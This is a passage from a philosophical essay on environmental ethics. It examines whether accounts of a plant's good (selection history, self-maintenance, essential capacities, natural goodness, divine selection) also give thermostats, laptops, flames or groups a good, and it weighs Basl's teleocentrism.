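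The weeds show that a trait's history can involve intentions, but the farmers didn't intend the resistance. Basl and Sandler also imagine a case in which the result is intended. Parents use genetics and upbringing to predispose their child to become a musician, and she grows up wanting very much to be one and works toward it. Her parents' intentions help explain her goal, but it is still her goal. Basl and Sandler conclude that we shouldn't confuse what explains a goal with whose goal it is.

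They are right about the child. But she has a mind, and her goal is hers because she wants to achieve it. If we discovered that her parents had never tried to influence her, she would still have the same goal. A thermostat doesn't want anything. According to the selection account, it has the end of regulating temperature only because of how it came to have its parts. If the same parts had fallen together by chance, it would have no end, like Basl's accidental clock.

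Taylor may still be wrong, since designers may be able to give a thing ends that then belong to it. But the example of the musician doesn't show that they do, because her goal is her own in virtue of her mind, which a thermostat lacks. Basl and Sandler need another explanation of why a mindless thing's end belongs to it and not to its designer.

### Things made for use

Taylor might have meant instead that artifacts exist to serve people's ends. Basl and Sandler call this *use derivativeness*. Many organisms are useful to others, and species that evolve together may each have traits because those traits benefit the other. But clownfish didn't create sea anemones to live in, the way people create thermostats to keep themselves comfortable.

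Basl and Sandler answer with organisms bred for particular uses. People bred some dogs to catch rats and others to herd sheep, but breaking a dog's leg is bad for the dog as well as for its owner. People also bred blueberry bushes to produce more and tastier fruit. Alkaline soil reduces the yield, but it also slows a bush's growth and makes it less hardy and less resistant to disease. Basl and Sandler say this is bad for the bush.

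The dogs are a weak example because a sentientist can explain the harm by the pain. The bushes are a better example because they presumably feel nothing. But wild blueberry bushes already had the ends of growing and resisting disease before breeders changed some of their traits. These examples show that being useful to people doesn't take away a good that a living thing already has, but not that something can get a good of its own entirely from people who want to use it, as a thermostat would have to.

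Basl and Sandler say that whether a thing has a good depends on whether it is teleologically organized, so it makes no difference whether people modified an existing organism or created a new one from scratch. But this relies on their own theory of what gives a thing a good, and a critic who thinks that being made for use matters won't accept that theory without an independent reason.

For their best attempt at an independent reason, they imagine a world in which humans have gone extinct. It seems plausible to them that sitting in water would be bad for our cast-iron pans, that rusting would be bad for our cars and that catching fire would be bad for our computers. This is a good test of Taylor's claim that a car's need for oil is really its owner's, because there are no owners left. People also say things like "water is bad for electronics," and biocentrists who rely on the way we talk about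 trees can't simply dismiss the way we talk about pans.

Still, the pan is a weaker example than the blueberry bushes. Moosavi points out that when people say washing a knife by hand is good for it, they usually mean that it helps the knife work well. The rusty pan may seem worse off because we imagine how badly it would cook an egg. Rust is also bad for the pan only relative to a purpose. If an artist had made an identical pan as a sculpture that was supposed to rust, the water would be doing what she wanted. The selection account also implies this, so the sculpture doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that the purposes of vanished people still determine what is good or bad for the pan.

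### Who benefits

Moosavi thinks that Basl and Sandler have missed what makes an artifact's ends derivative. They discuss whether people cause artifacts to exist or to have certain capacities, but she argues that people's ends are part of what makes something an artifact's function. A car can carry passengers and make noise. Carrying passengers is its function, and making noise isn't, partly because people want cars to carry them. This doesn't mean that each driver can choose his car's function. A driver who uses his car to intimidate cyclists doesn't make that its function.

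She compares artifacts to organs. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping serves the animal, and we don't conclude that the heart itself has interests. Likewise, the car has the function of carrying passengers because this serves people, so we have no reason to conclude that the car has interests. The only difference is that the heart is inside the animal it serves, while the car is outside the people it serves.

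A tree's survival, by contrast, can be an end even if it serves nobody else. Moosavi argues that this is also true of organisms that people have changed or designed. A Merino sheep has the end of producing long wool because people wanted wool, but it also has ends such as surviving and developing, which don't depend on what people want. She cites a related observation by the philosopher Daniel Nicholson that a thermostat and its parts both have functions, whereas we give functions to the parts of an organism such as a maple but not usually to the whole organism.

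Her argument for plants starts from the claim that a function always implies that somebody or something benefits from it. Some functions of a plant's parts don't depend on benefits to anything outside the plant, so the plant itself must benefit from them. That first claim comes from a *value-based* theory of functions, defended by Bedau and Peter McLaughlin, which holds that calling something a function assumes that it leads to a good outcome for someone or something.

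Moosavi argues that this theory doesn't assume what biocentrists need to prove, because philosophers of biology defend it for reasons unrelated to biocentrism and it doesn't say in advance which things benefit. She admits that her argument works only if the theory is correct. A sentientist can reject the theory and say that roots absorb water because selection favored roots that did so, without assuming that this benefits anything.

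This is the most defensible of the proposed differences. It excludes cars, pans and hearts but includes blueberry bushes and designed bacteria. It also explains why it matters that people make thermostats for their own use, which Taylor's distinction didn't make clear.

Basl's account assigns ends to the level at which selection operated, and this leaves a gap. Engineers choose a fan because it keeps a laptop running, and they want the laptop to run because that helps people. If the heart's end belongs to the animal because hearts spread by helping animals, then by the same reasoning the laptop's end seems to belong to the people it helps. Basl could reply that a heart is part of an animal and a laptop isn't part of its user, but that difference doesn't show that the laptop itself benefits when it works.

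But a biocentrist can't simply add this difference to the selection account as another condition, because that account says that history alone gives a thing its ends and that those ends determine what is good for it. To use Moosavi's answer, a biocentrist would have to accept that some things benefit from their ends for a reason other than selection.

The boundary may not fall around living things, either. Suppose engineers build a robot that gathers energy, repairs itself and makes copies of itself. They build it only to see whether they can, and it keeps going after they die. The robot's survival serves its makers no more than Arto's would. If Arto has an interest in surviving because its survival doesn't depend on anyone else's ends, it is hard to see why the robot doesn't have one too. Moosavi says artifacts have ends only in relation to human ends, but that seems more obvious for cars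 than for this robot. A biocentrist who wants to include Arto and exclude the robot would have to explain why it matters that only Arto is alive.

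## Whether another account of a thing's good would spare biocentrism

On Basl's account, a thermostat has a good of its own because a thing's good depends on the history of its parts, and a designer can supply such a history just as evolution can. A biocentrist might therefore look for a different account of what is good for a plant. That account would have to imply that plants have a good and artifacts don't, without implying that something equally awkward for biocentrism has one.

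McShane also has a reason, unrelated to thermostats, to look for another account of a thing's good. She argues that selection history is a bad guide even to the interests of plants.

### Four cases against selection history

Stomata are the pores through which a plant's leaves release water vapor. McShane imagines a plant whose ancestors lived somewhere warm and wet. Releasing a lot of water cooled them, and they could easily replace it, so selection favored stomata that released water quickly. Then the climate turns cool and dry. The stomata still have the function of releasing a lot of water, but doing so now dries the plant out. Even keeping the ability to do it brings the plant no benefit and probably puts it at some disadvantage. McShane calls the idea that selection determines interests "deeply conservative", because it implies that whatever worked for a plant's ancestors is best for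 the plant.

She assumes here that dying is bad for living things. A sentientist would deny this about plants, but a biocentrist can hardly do so.

Her second case is a car that she designs to explode when she presses a button. The button's purpose is to blow up the car, so on Basl's account the explosion should be good for the car. But if anything is bad for a car, being blown up is. Readers can see the problem even if they doubt that cars have a welfare. Basl's account seems to make it impossible to design something that harms itself, because any purpose the designer gave it would count as part of its good.

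Basl has a partial answer. Carrying passengers is also one of the car's ends, and the explosion frustrates it, so by his definition the explosion is good for the car in one respect and bad for it in others. And when an object's only purpose is to explode, as with a firework, people do say that damp is bad for it.

This answer is harder to accept when the designed thing is alive. *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (Holm 2012) mentions oncomice, laboratory mice with a gene that people selected because it causes cancer. Cancer is clearly not in a mouse's interest. Basl assigns an end to whatever level selection operated on, but that rule doesn't help him if researchers keep and breed whole mice because they get cancer. He can say that cancer frustrates the mouse's other ends and causes it pain, but he still has to count the cancer as good for the mouse in one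 respect.

McShane's third case is a plant with a random mutation that helps it in a way that helped none of its ancestors. The new trait has no selection history, so she argues that its effects can't be among the plant's interests, even if they keep the plant alive. This objection works against a theory on which a plant's interests consist in its parts doing what selection favored. But Basl's definition is broader, because it counts something as good for a plant if it promotes any of the plant's ends, including survival. Suppose the mutation makes the leaves taste bad to a newly arrived beetle. The bad taste has no purpose yet, but it helps the plant survive, so Basl can call it good for the plant, just as a rainy week in a dry summer is.

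In the last case, a plant responds to drought by putting all its energy into seeds. It dies, but it leaves more offspring than if it had saved itself, so selection can favor the response. McShane describes this as self-sacrifice. If a plant can sacrifice its welfare to reproduce, its welfare can't be the same as reproductive success. She notes that Holm and John Nolt, another environmental philosopher, are inclined to leave reproduction out of a plant's welfare altogether.

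This case is less clear than that of the stomata. Many plants flower once and then die, and a gardener might say that such a plant had done very well. We can call its death a sacrifice only if we already think that survival is what is good for it.

### Basl's reply from nested ends

Basl answers the stomata case in a footnote to his 2019 book, which McShane discusses. Following Goode and Griffiths, who wrote about how biologists describe selection, he says an organism's ends are *nested*. The stomata have the ends of releasing water quickly, releasing it at a rate that suits the plant's surroundings, and helping the plant survive and reproduce. All three descriptions are correct. Goode and Griffiths think biologists should choose among such descriptions according to what they want to explain. Basl leaves open which end takes priority when the ends conflict.

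McShane replies that a theory of welfare has to settle this. The most general ends have to come first, because a narrower end that kills the plant can't be one of its interests. Rapid water loss would then be good for the plant only where it suits the surroundings and so helps the plant survive. This revision gives the right answer about the stomata. McShane thinks it still fails because of helpful mutations, but Basl's definition already covers those, so his reply is better than she thinks.

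The reply makes history less important, though. If survival and reproduction override every narrower end, we can find out what is good for a plant mostly by asking what keeps it alive and fertile now. We would need its history only to explain why survival is one of its ends. If its present activity could explain that, we wouldn't need its history at all.

Nested ends also make it hard to say what is good for the thermostat. It switches on the furnace to keep the room warm, and it keeps the room warm to keep people comfortable. If the most general end takes priority, then what is good for the thermostat is whatever keeps people comfortable, which might include throwing it away and buying a better one. Basl could end the series at keeping the room warm, but he would need a reason to stop there.

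### Other accounts of function

A biocentrist could keep the idea that a plant's good depends on its parts' functions and replace only the selection account of functions. McShane considers two replacements. One is Cummins's account, which treats functions as contributions to a larger system. This gives a part too many functions. A tree's xylem, the tissue that carries water up from the roots, contributes to the tree's circulation, but it also contributes to an economy's capacity to make woodworkers rich, and nothing in the account favors one system over the other. A theory of welfare based on this account would imply that a tree is better off when its xylem makes woodworkers richer.

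Bigelow and Pargetter's account does better because it is based on an organism's own chances of surviving and reproducing. It wrongly implies that a stain has a purpose if it makes loggers pass over a maple. But the stain does seem good for the tree, so this problem for a theory of purposes is an advantage in a theory of benefit.

McShane still objects that this account measures welfare by reproductive success and so gives the wrong answer about the plant that dies to set seed. She also reports Godfrey-Smith's observation that Bigelow and Pargetter measure an organism's chances in its "natural habitat," which depends on where its kind has lived recently. A biocentrist could fix this by measuring the plant's chances in its actual surroundings instead.

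But she would still need to say why better chances of survival are good for a maple while rustproofing, which improves a car's chances of lasting, is not good for the car. Saying that the account applies only to creatures would repeat the distinction she is trying to explain.

### Ends from self-maintenance

The organizational account tries to explain the difference by what a living thing does. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, start with things that help to keep themselves going, such as a candle flame. Burning produces the flame, which sustains the burning by keeping the temperature high enough, vaporizing wax, and setting up air currents that bring in oxygen and carry off waste gases. They call this kind of causal loop *organizational closure*. A rock lacks it because nothing the rock does keeps it in existence, even though it may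 last much longer than a flame.

Closure is meant to provide two things that biocentrists used to get from natural selection. One is an explanation of why a part is there. An animal has a heart because its heart pumps blood; without the pumping, the animal would die, and its heart with it. This explanation satisfies both of Wright's conditions without reference to ancestors. The other is a standard that a part can fail to meet. A self-maintaining system must do certain things to keep existing, and on this account those requirements determine what its parts are supposed to do.

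Flames and hurricanes have closure, but Mossio and colleagues don't think that their parts have functions. The ingredients of a flame all contribute to a single pattern, and nobody can pick out parts that do different jobs. A cell makes distinct structures that contribute in different ways, which Mossio and colleagues call *organizational differentiation*. Its membrane keeps the right concentration of chemicals inside, and its DNA serves as a template for new proteins, which decay quickly.

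To show where it begins, they imagine a set of molecules that only copy themselves. However complicated these molecules are, they have no functions. Then some of them start producing a second kind of molecule, which forms a membrane around the whole set and keeps the raw materials concentrated. The two kinds of molecule now make different contributions, and both have functions.

On their full definition, a part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

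- The part contributes to maintaining the organization of the system.
- That organization helps to produce and maintain the part.
- The system is organizationally differentiated.

Holm adapted this work into an account of interests, on which a nonsentient organism has an interest in whatever contributes to its self-maintenance. Losing its leaves in late summer is bad for a maple because the tree loses sugar that it needs to maintain itself. The bacterium Arto has an interest in a working membrane because the membrane lets in matter that Arto uses to stay alive and to repair the membrane. Arto has this interest even though engineers designed it. A flower that formed by chance would have a good too, so a biocentrist who accepts Holm's account no longer has to say that only one of two identical flowers can suffer from drought.

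The account is also easier to apply. Biologists can often see how an organism maintains itself by studying its structure and activity, whereas the selection history of even a simple organism can be hard to reconstruct. The account also correctly implies that cancer is bad for oncomice, because cancer interferes with a mouse's self-maintenance whatever anyone selected the mouse for.

Holm's definition has a consequence that may bother biocentrists. Making nectar does nothing to keep a plant alive, so on this definition a plant has no interest in attracting pollinators. Likewise, a frost that killed a cherry tree's blossoms but spared the rest of the tree would not harm the tree.

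### Flames, hurricanes and laptops

On Holm's account, a thermostat has no interests, because helping to keep a room warm doesn't keep the thermostat in existence. Flames and hurricanes do have interests, so someone who blows out a candle harms the flame. Holm recognizes this as the main problem for his account and accepts the result. He thinks a scientific account of purposes may change our view of which things have them, and adds that a flame's interests may not matter morally.

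A biocentrist can't give this answer if she thinks a maple matters because it has interests of this kind. If self-maintenance gives the maple a good that we should consider, she has to explain why the hurricane's good doesn't count, which is the same dilemma she faced with thermostats.

In his 2012 reply to Holm, Basl says he thinks it would be arbitrary to hold that self-maintenance produces interests only in living things. Both his account and Holm's give up the idea that only organisms have goods of their own, but Holm's requires larger concessions. Basl allows that a candle flame might count as an artifact, but he considers a natural hurricane a paradigm of something with no function or purpose.

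Holm mentions another option: requiring differentiation as well as self-maintenance. This excludes flames and hurricanes without mentioning life, so it avoids Basl's charge of arbitrariness, at least in its original form. It also helps exclude artifacts. Holm defines self-maintenance as helping to maintain at least *some* of the conditions a system needs to exist. A laptop's fan keeps its processor from overheating, so a laptop seems to meet this definition about as well as a flame does. The stricter conditions exclude the laptop because it doesn't make its own fan as a maple makes its own leaves.

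But Mossio, Saborido and Moreno introduced differentiation to explain when the parts of a system have functions, not whether the system can be harmed. A flame depends on its own activity just as a cell does. If that dependence gives the cell interests, it isn't clear why the flame would need anything like organs to have them too.

Mossio and Bich (2014) narrow the account in another way, arguing that only some circular processes count as a system determining itself. In organisms, the loop consists of structures that depend on one another, each of which constrains the processes that make up the organism. McShane notes that Mossio and Bich themselves admit this narrower account may not exclude every nonliving thing.

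Future robots raise the same issue. Mossio and colleagues say that all known closed and differentiated systems are alive, but leave open whether a nonliving system could be one. Holm accepts that complex robots might someday have the required organization. He replies that the claim that organisms and artifacts differ is empirical, so it can be true of every artifact so far without being true of all future ones.

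A biocentrist could go further and say that a robot that really made and maintained itself would be alive. Biocentrism would then exclude can openers, thermostats and cars, and include only those artifacts that were also alive. This is the best result any of these accounts offers her on artifacts, but it depends on the claim that self-maintenance gives a thing a good.

### Why self-maintenance should matter

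McShane sees no reason to accept that claim. Holm's account implies that a thing can be harmed if it maintains itself but not if something else maintains it. We don't think this way about people. Someone who depends on others for money can still suffer economic harm, and ethicists usually say that people who can't survive alone have stronger interests because of their dependence.

The comparison with dependent people is weaker than it looks, because they still breathe, digest food and heal, and so maintain themselves in the relevant sense. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno also say that self-maintenance doesn't require independence from one's surroundings. A houseplant that would die without its owner still uses the water she gives it to grow leaves and roots. So Holm's account excludes few organisms, if any.

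But McShane's question doesn't depend on that comparison. Imagine two flames that look alike. One keeps itself hot enough to go on burning, while an electric spark relights the other many times a second. Holm's account implies that putting out both harms the first far more clearly than the second, but it is hard to see what the first has lost that the second hasn't.

Moosavi thinks that the organizational account has the same defect as the selection account. It may explain why a heart persists by pointing to what the heart does, but this doesn't show that anything benefits from what the heart does. Similarly, the fact that a flame must vaporize wax to keep burning doesn't settle whether it is good for the flame to keep burning.

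A biocentrist could answer that survival is good for anything that works to survive. Many people would accept this about maples, but few would accept it about flames. Basl relies on a similar intuition when he says that achieving an end is good for whatever has the end. So the organizational account improves on his mainly in which things it counts as having a good, and it offers no better explanation of why those things can be harmed.

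### Fulfilling a nature

Robin Attfield defended an older view in his 1981 article "The Good of Trees." As McShane describes it, a plant's good is the fulfillment of its nature, meaning its *essential capacities*. A capacity is essential to maples if a species in which most members lacked it would not be the maple species. Growing and photosynthesizing are plausible examples. Acid rain is bad for a maple because it keeps the tree from developing or using such capacities, and we can judge this without knowing why its ancestors evolved them.

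This view handles some of the earlier cases well. Rapid water loss is probably not essential to the plant in McShane's example, so it doesn't have to count as good for the plant in a dry climate. And a plant that dies while setting seed may be fulfilling its nature.

Attfield says that artifacts and things without inherited capacities cannot have a natural fulfillment, which rules out thermostats, flames and hurricanes. But Arto didn't inherit anything either, because biologists would have assembled it from nonliving materials. Taken literally, the inheritance requirement implies that Arto has no good but that its offspring have one, even though they may be exactly like it. Attfield would probably not welcome this result, since McShane lists him among those who find it counterintuitive that a synthetic plant should lack interests. If he drops this requirement, he needs another reason to exclude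 machines, which also have capacities essential to being the kinds of machine they are.

McShane sees a similarity between Attfield's view and the *natural goodness* view of Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse. On the natural goodness view, we evaluate an organism by how things of its kind live. Oaks need deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. The standard for a plant therefore doesn't depend on what people want from it.

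A standard based on a thing's kind faces two difficulties. First, an oak growing in thin soil over rock might do better with shallow, spreading roots, so this standard can be as conservative as one based on selection. Second, corkscrews also belong to a kind, and a corkscrew that can't grip a cork is a defective one. Defenders of natural goodness can reply that an oak's standard comes from what oaks need to live, while a corkscrew's comes from what people need. But then that difference is what excludes corkscrews, and it is close to Taylor's distinction between original and derivative goals.

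It is also unclear whether either view is about welfare. The philosopher Wayne Sumner argued in 1996 that accounts like Attfield's describe an organism's excellence as a member of its kind, and that a thing can be excellent without being well off. A dog, for example, might be a perfect specimen and still be miserable. Since a plant can't be miserable, a biocentrist may say that there is no gap between its excellence and its welfare, while a sentientist will say that it has excellence but no welfare.

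### Divine selection

In his review of Basl's book, Dunnington suggests that a theist could avoid the argument by grounding ends in divine selection, so that a thing has a welfare only if God selected it for some purpose. Maples could then have a welfare that thermostats lack. A theist who is also a holist could say the same about species and ecosystems. Dunnington therefore thinks Basl's arguments are less conclusive against biocentrists who reject naturalism, the view that nature is all there is.

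Basing a thing's good on God's purposes would spare biocentrism only with further claims about those purposes. If God has a purpose for everything, then hurricanes and perhaps thermostats have a welfare too. If God's purposes extend only to the organisms God created, then bacteria that biologists build from scratch may have no welfare.

Taylor's worry about derivative goals also applies, since a maple's goals would belong to God just as a machine's belong to its makers. A theist could reply that God made maples to flourish for their own sake, while people make thermostats to use them. That difference is real, but it concerns what the maker wanted, and an engineer could also build a machine just so that it would keep going. The theist would have to add that God's wanting this, unlike an engineer's, gives a thing a good.

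| Account | Does it give plants a good? | Does it keep artifacts out? | Awkward results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection history | Yes, if achieving an end benefits whatever has it | No | Cancer is partly good for an oncomouse |
| Self-maintenance | Yes, if continuing to exist is good for a thing that maintains itself | Thermostats, yes; laptops, perhaps not | Flames and hurricanes have interests |
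| Self-maintenance with differentiation | On the same assumption | Yes, so far | It is unclear why differentiation matters to harm |
| Essential capacities | Yes, if fulfilling its nature benefits a plant | Yes, by requiring inheritance | Arto has no good, but its offspring do |
| Natural goodness | It gives them a standard, which may not be a welfare | Only with a reason to treat living kinds differently | An oak can be defective in a way that helps it |
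| Divine selection | Yes, if God has purposes for them | Only if God has no purposes for artifacts | The result depends on theology |

### Five claims

McShane lists five claims and argues that if the etiological account of interests fails, at least one of them must be given up. She orders them by how much giving up each one would change biocentrism, from least to most.

1. The etiological account of function is the best account of function.
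2. The relevant kind of teleological organization consists in having parts or traits with functions.
3. If a thing has a good of its own, that is because it has some kind of teleological organization.
4. What distinguishes things with biological interests is that they have a good of their own.
5. Biological interests exist.

Someone who adopts Bigelow and Pargetter's account gives up claim 1. Basl can give it up too, because he bases interests on ends and takes no position on what functions are. His claim that selection is the source of ends is the one open to challenge. Holm gives up claim 2, since on his account self-maintenance is more basic than the functions of parts.

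Giving up claim 3 would mean that biocentrists chose the wrong similarity between plants and people. They asked what plants share with people but not with rocks, and noticed that people have conscious aims and plants have something like aims. Some other similarity might better explain why both can be harmed. McShane knows of no biocentrist who has worked out such an account, though Attfield's appeal to capacities may come close, because a capacity need not be *for* anything.

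Claim 4 was a way of excluding cars, and McShane finds it hard to say exactly what it requires. Perhaps a thing has a good of its own if something could still be good for it even if no other being had interests or preferences. She objects that organisms often depend on one another. Some soil conditions are bad for trees only because they are bad for rhizobia, bacteria that live among the roots and supply nitrogen. But the tree needs nitrogen for itself, and the bacteria are its way of getting it, so this example doesn't show that the tree's good is the bacteria's good. Giving up the claim would also create problems outside environmental ethics. McShane points out that Tom Regan's case for considering each animal separately depends on each animal having its own good, and that political philosophers rely on the same idea when they say that laws must be justifiable to every citizen.

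Giving up claim 5 means agreeing with sentientists that poisoning an oak's roots damages the tree without harming it. Much of what people say about plants would then be false or metaphorical. McShane suggests that it still seems true because people may be disposed to see effort and intention in living things, much as they see purposes in chance events. She doesn't say which claim should go. In her view, a biocentrist who wants to keep claim 5 needs to explain why damage to a plant harms it, and a better theory of functions isn't enough to explain that.

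## The first horn: extending moral concern to artifacts

A biocentrist could answer the dilemma by accepting that a thermostat's good deserves moral consideration, as a maple's does. Basl thinks consistency requires this of anyone who says it about the maple, but he also thinks the resulting view, teleocentrism, is false.

### From biocentrism to teleocentrism

Basl demands this consistency in *The Moral Irrelevance of Biological Welfare*, the sixth chapter of his 2019 book. If the maple's welfare gives us a reason to treat the tree with care simply because it is welfare, then a corkscrew's welfare gives us a reason to treat it with care too.

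A biocentrist might return to the differences between organisms and artifacts that she used earlier, such as life and natural origins, but now use them to explain whose good counts instead of who has a good. This use is better in one respect, because the selection account rules out life as a factor in whether a thing has a good but doesn't address which goods matter. Still, biocentrists such as Taylor and Varner used a bacterium's good to explain why its life matters, so they can't also use its life to explain why its good matters unless they have more to say about life.

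The appeal to natural origins faces a further problem, which Basl credits to an anonymous referee. Some artifacts may result from cultural selection, in which people copy the designs that work and drop the rest. If corkscrews got their shape this way, their history resembles a maple's more than the word "design" suggests.

The chapter's abstract defines teleocentrism as the view that everything teleologically organized has a welfare. Basl accepts this, so he must be rejecting the further claim that this welfare matters morally wherever it occurs. According to Moosavi, he finds it counterintuitive but "ultimately palatable" that artifacts have interests. But the dilemma, as Dunnington describes it, depends on the idea that nobody will want to give corkscrews direct moral status.

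A teleocentrist could call this inconsistent, because if we can be persuaded by a good theory that a corkscrew has interests, we should also be open to being persuaded that those interests count. Basl could reply that accepting the second claim commits us to more. Someone can believe that rust is bad for a pan without changing how they live, but a reason to protect the pan for its own sake is a reason to act. That reply makes it important to know what teleocentrism would require people to do.

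### The laptop, the pan and the land mine

Suppose a woman plans to shred her old laptop, which still works. She has ordinary reasons not to, since somebody else might use it and its metals might pollute the soil. If nobody wants the laptop and the recycler recovers all the metal, a sentientist sees no reason left to spare it, but a teleocentrist thinks one remains, because shredding the laptop frustrates all of its ends.

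This reason may be so weak that wanting a free shelf outweighs it. But if the woman could leave the laptop running in a cupboard without burdening anyone, teleocentrism implies that she should, for the laptop's sake. It also implies that someone who passes an abandoned cast-iron pan in the rain has some reason to bring it inside, even if nobody will ever cook with it again.

These results are odd, but a teleocentrist can say that they seem odd only because we rarely think about such weak reasons. A land mine is a harder case for her. Its end is to explode when someone steps on it, so an engineer who defuses it frustrates that end. The teleocentrist will agree that he should defuse it, since a person's life matters far more. But she has to count the defusing as a small loss to the mine, and most people would say the mine loses nothing.

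A biocentrist can't use this case to show that her view is better. The parasite that causes malaria also has ends, and it achieves them by making people ill. If its good counts a little, as biocentrism implies, then curing a patient involves a small loss to the parasite. Someone who finds that acceptable has less reason to object to the same result about the mine, while someone who finds the result about the mine absurd should ask whether it is any less absurd for the parasite just because the parasite is alive.

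### Why groups may count as well

Biocentrists have wanted to exclude ecosystems as well as machines from moral concern. On their view, a maple grows upward to soak up the sun, not to provide food for the animals around it, and the forest as a whole has no ends. In his article on the trilemma, Basl calls this *teleological individualism*, the view that organisms, including mindless ones, are goal-directed wholes, while species and ecosystems are mere assemblages of organisms.

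The philosophers Elliott Sober and Jay Odenbaugh argued that ecosystems have no ends because natural selection doesn't act on them. Harley Cahen said the same about all biological groups. He warned against mistaking a byproduct of what individuals do for a goal of the group.

This way of excluding groups depends on which things are *units of selection*, the biologists' term for whatever selection operates on. Basl assigns ends to the level at which selection operated. If groups are units of selection, they may have ends and therefore a welfare. If organisms are not units of selection, they have no ends. So the biocentrist needs organisms to be the only units of selection. To meet the requirements of nonarbitrariness and nonderivativeness, she also needs this to be an objective fact and the ends to be the organism's own. Basl considers three families of views about the units of selection and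 argues that none of them meets all these conditions.

**Conventionalism** is the view that there is no fact about the level at which selection operates. Biologists can often describe the same process as selection among groups, organisms or genes, and they choose whichever description is most useful. A biocentrist could describe every case as selection among organisms, but then whether a maple has ends would depend on how people want to model its evolution, which would make those ends arbitrary and derivative. Other people would be equally entitled to choose genes or, in some cases, groups.

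Basl considers a possible reply based on McShane's earlier work on ecosystem health. She argued that even if our choices settle what belongs to an ecosystem, the ecosystem we have picked out may still be healthy or unhealthy. On this reply, a maple might likewise have real ends even though we chose the level of description. Basl answers that the reply wouldn't help, because groups could then have real ends too.

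**Multi-level realism** is the view that there is a fact about the level at which selection operates, and that it can operate at many levels, from genes up to ecosystems. In the best-known version, from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, organisms form a group with respect to a trait when the fitness of each depends on which variant of the trait the others have.

Basl gives the example of animals that pair for life and differ only in whether they share the food they gather. Altruists split their food with their partners, while selfish animals keep all of theirs. How well an altruist does depends on its partner, so each pair is a group with respect to sharing. If pairs of altruists leave more offspring than other pairs, selection among groups favors sharing. Within mixed pairs, selection among individuals favors selfishness, because the selfish partner receives food and gives none.

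Basl has to stipulate that pairs of altruists do best. If sharing only moved food from one partner to the other, every pair would have the same total. Sharing must add something, perhaps by preventing food from spoiling or helping both partners through bad days.

This view conflicts with the claim that only organisms can be units of selection. It makes the welfare of groups an empirical matter, which biologists would settle by finding out how often selection among groups occurs. Basl points to published examples, including Michael Wade's 1976 experiments on laboratory populations of flour beetles.

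**Reductionism** looks more promising for biocentrists, because its defenders developed it partly to argue against selection among groups. Its most famous form is Richard Dawkins's "gene's eye view." On this view, selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves, and bodies are their vehicles. This explains why a parent might sacrifice itself for its young, which carry copies of its genes. But it also makes genes the main units of selection, and no biocentrist thinks genes are what matter morally.

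A defender of life-centered ethics could reply that organisms, as vehicles for genes, also have ends, since a maple's body exists to spread the maple's genes. Basl answers that groups can also be vehicles for genes. Biologists and philosophers of biology no longer widely accept the gene's eye view in any case, though it remains popular with the public.

The other form of reductionism starts from conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Selection occurs in a population when its members vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring inherit the differences. These conditions don't require the members to be organisms, so groups can meet them. George Williams argued in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* that biologists should nevertheless prefer lower-level explanations because they are simpler.

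Basl replies that if a population isn't divided into groups that meet Lewontin's conditions, selection among groups can't explain anything, and simplicity is irrelevant. If the groups do meet the conditions, appealing to selection among them adds nothing mysterious to the world, because the groups already exist and vary in ways that affect how well they reproduce.

A biocentrist could still bet that selection never operates above the level of organisms. Basl thinks this is a bad bet, and he notes that even Godfrey-Smith, who sets demanding conditions for groups, accepts that bee colonies may meet some of them. Biocentrists had believed that the nature of selection ruled out a welfare for groups, but the bet would make that conclusion depend on what biologists find.

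### Which groups would qualify

Basl concludes that beehives, ant colonies and some symbiotic communities may be units of selection, while whole species and ecosystems probably are not. So teleocentrism would give moral status to some groups, but not to the ones that holists have most wanted to protect.

Including a hive shouldn't trouble a biocentrist much. Many people already compare a hive to a single organism, and she might be glad to include it. The sharing pairs are stranger, because on Sober and Wilson's definition two animals can form a group with respect to one trait but not another. If such a pair has a welfare, it seems to have one only with respect to sharing. A biocentrist could reasonably require a thing to be more unified than this before it can have a good. But that condition wouldn't come from selection, and she would have to check that it still excludes thermostats.

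Some ecosystems may also have a good of their own. Basl cites experiments from 2000 in which William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and others artificially selected whole microbial ecosystems, in one case for their ability to break down the chemical 3-chloroaniline. If people's choices can give things ends, an ecosystem selected this way seems to have the end of breaking down that chemical. It would then have a good of its own, even though a forest would not.

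Varner, the biocentrist who tried to exclude artifacts by requiring natural selection, wrote an endorsement for Basl's book. He says Basl makes a compelling case that a plausible account of the interests of mindless organisms will extend to artifacts and to certain groups. Though not an argument, the endorsement carries some weight because the book criticizes Varner's own view.

### Counting without counting for much

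The best defense of teleocentrism is that it requires very little of us. Goodpaster distinguished whether a thing is morally considerable from how much it matters, so a teleocentrist can say that a corkscrew is morally considerable but that its good has almost no moral weight.

Basl's earlier position was close to this in practice. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, he concluded that even if current machines have interests because of their ends, those interests make no practical difference to what we should do. One reason to agree is that a machine's ends usually match its owner's. Someone who owns a laptop already wants it to run, so giving weight to the laptop's good changes nothing until she wants to get rid of it.

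Attfield developed the idea of unequal weights in most detail, though only for living things. *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory* (Carter, 2005) describes and criticizes his theory. Attfield thinks a living thing's good consists in its essential capacities, and he ranks more sophisticated ones, such as autonomy, above simpler ones, such as growth. In his view, many creatures may matter so little that we can ignore them unless large numbers are at stake, and even then the vital interests of more sophisticated creatures come first.

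Carter calls this the most impressive environmental ethic of its type, but he objects to what its ranking implies. He imagines a planet with about as much food as Earth. The planet could support either one billion people who develop their capacities fully or 25 billion whose minds are stunted by malnutrition. Attfield wants us to maximize value, counts possible people along with actual ones, and thinks it is better to develop many people's capacities a little than a few people's a lot. Carter argues that Attfield must therefore prefer the 25 billion, even if they crowd out many other species.

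Attfield replied that overpopulation would in fact destroy the ecosystems on which good lives depend. Carter answered that a theory shouldn't need such lucky facts to avoid a bad result. Much of this objection depends on Attfield's decision to count possible people, which a teleocentrist doesn't have to share. But Carter also makes a point that applies to any steep ranking. If harm to people already rules out an action, the harm to plants adds little or nothing to the case against it.

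### An illustration with numbers

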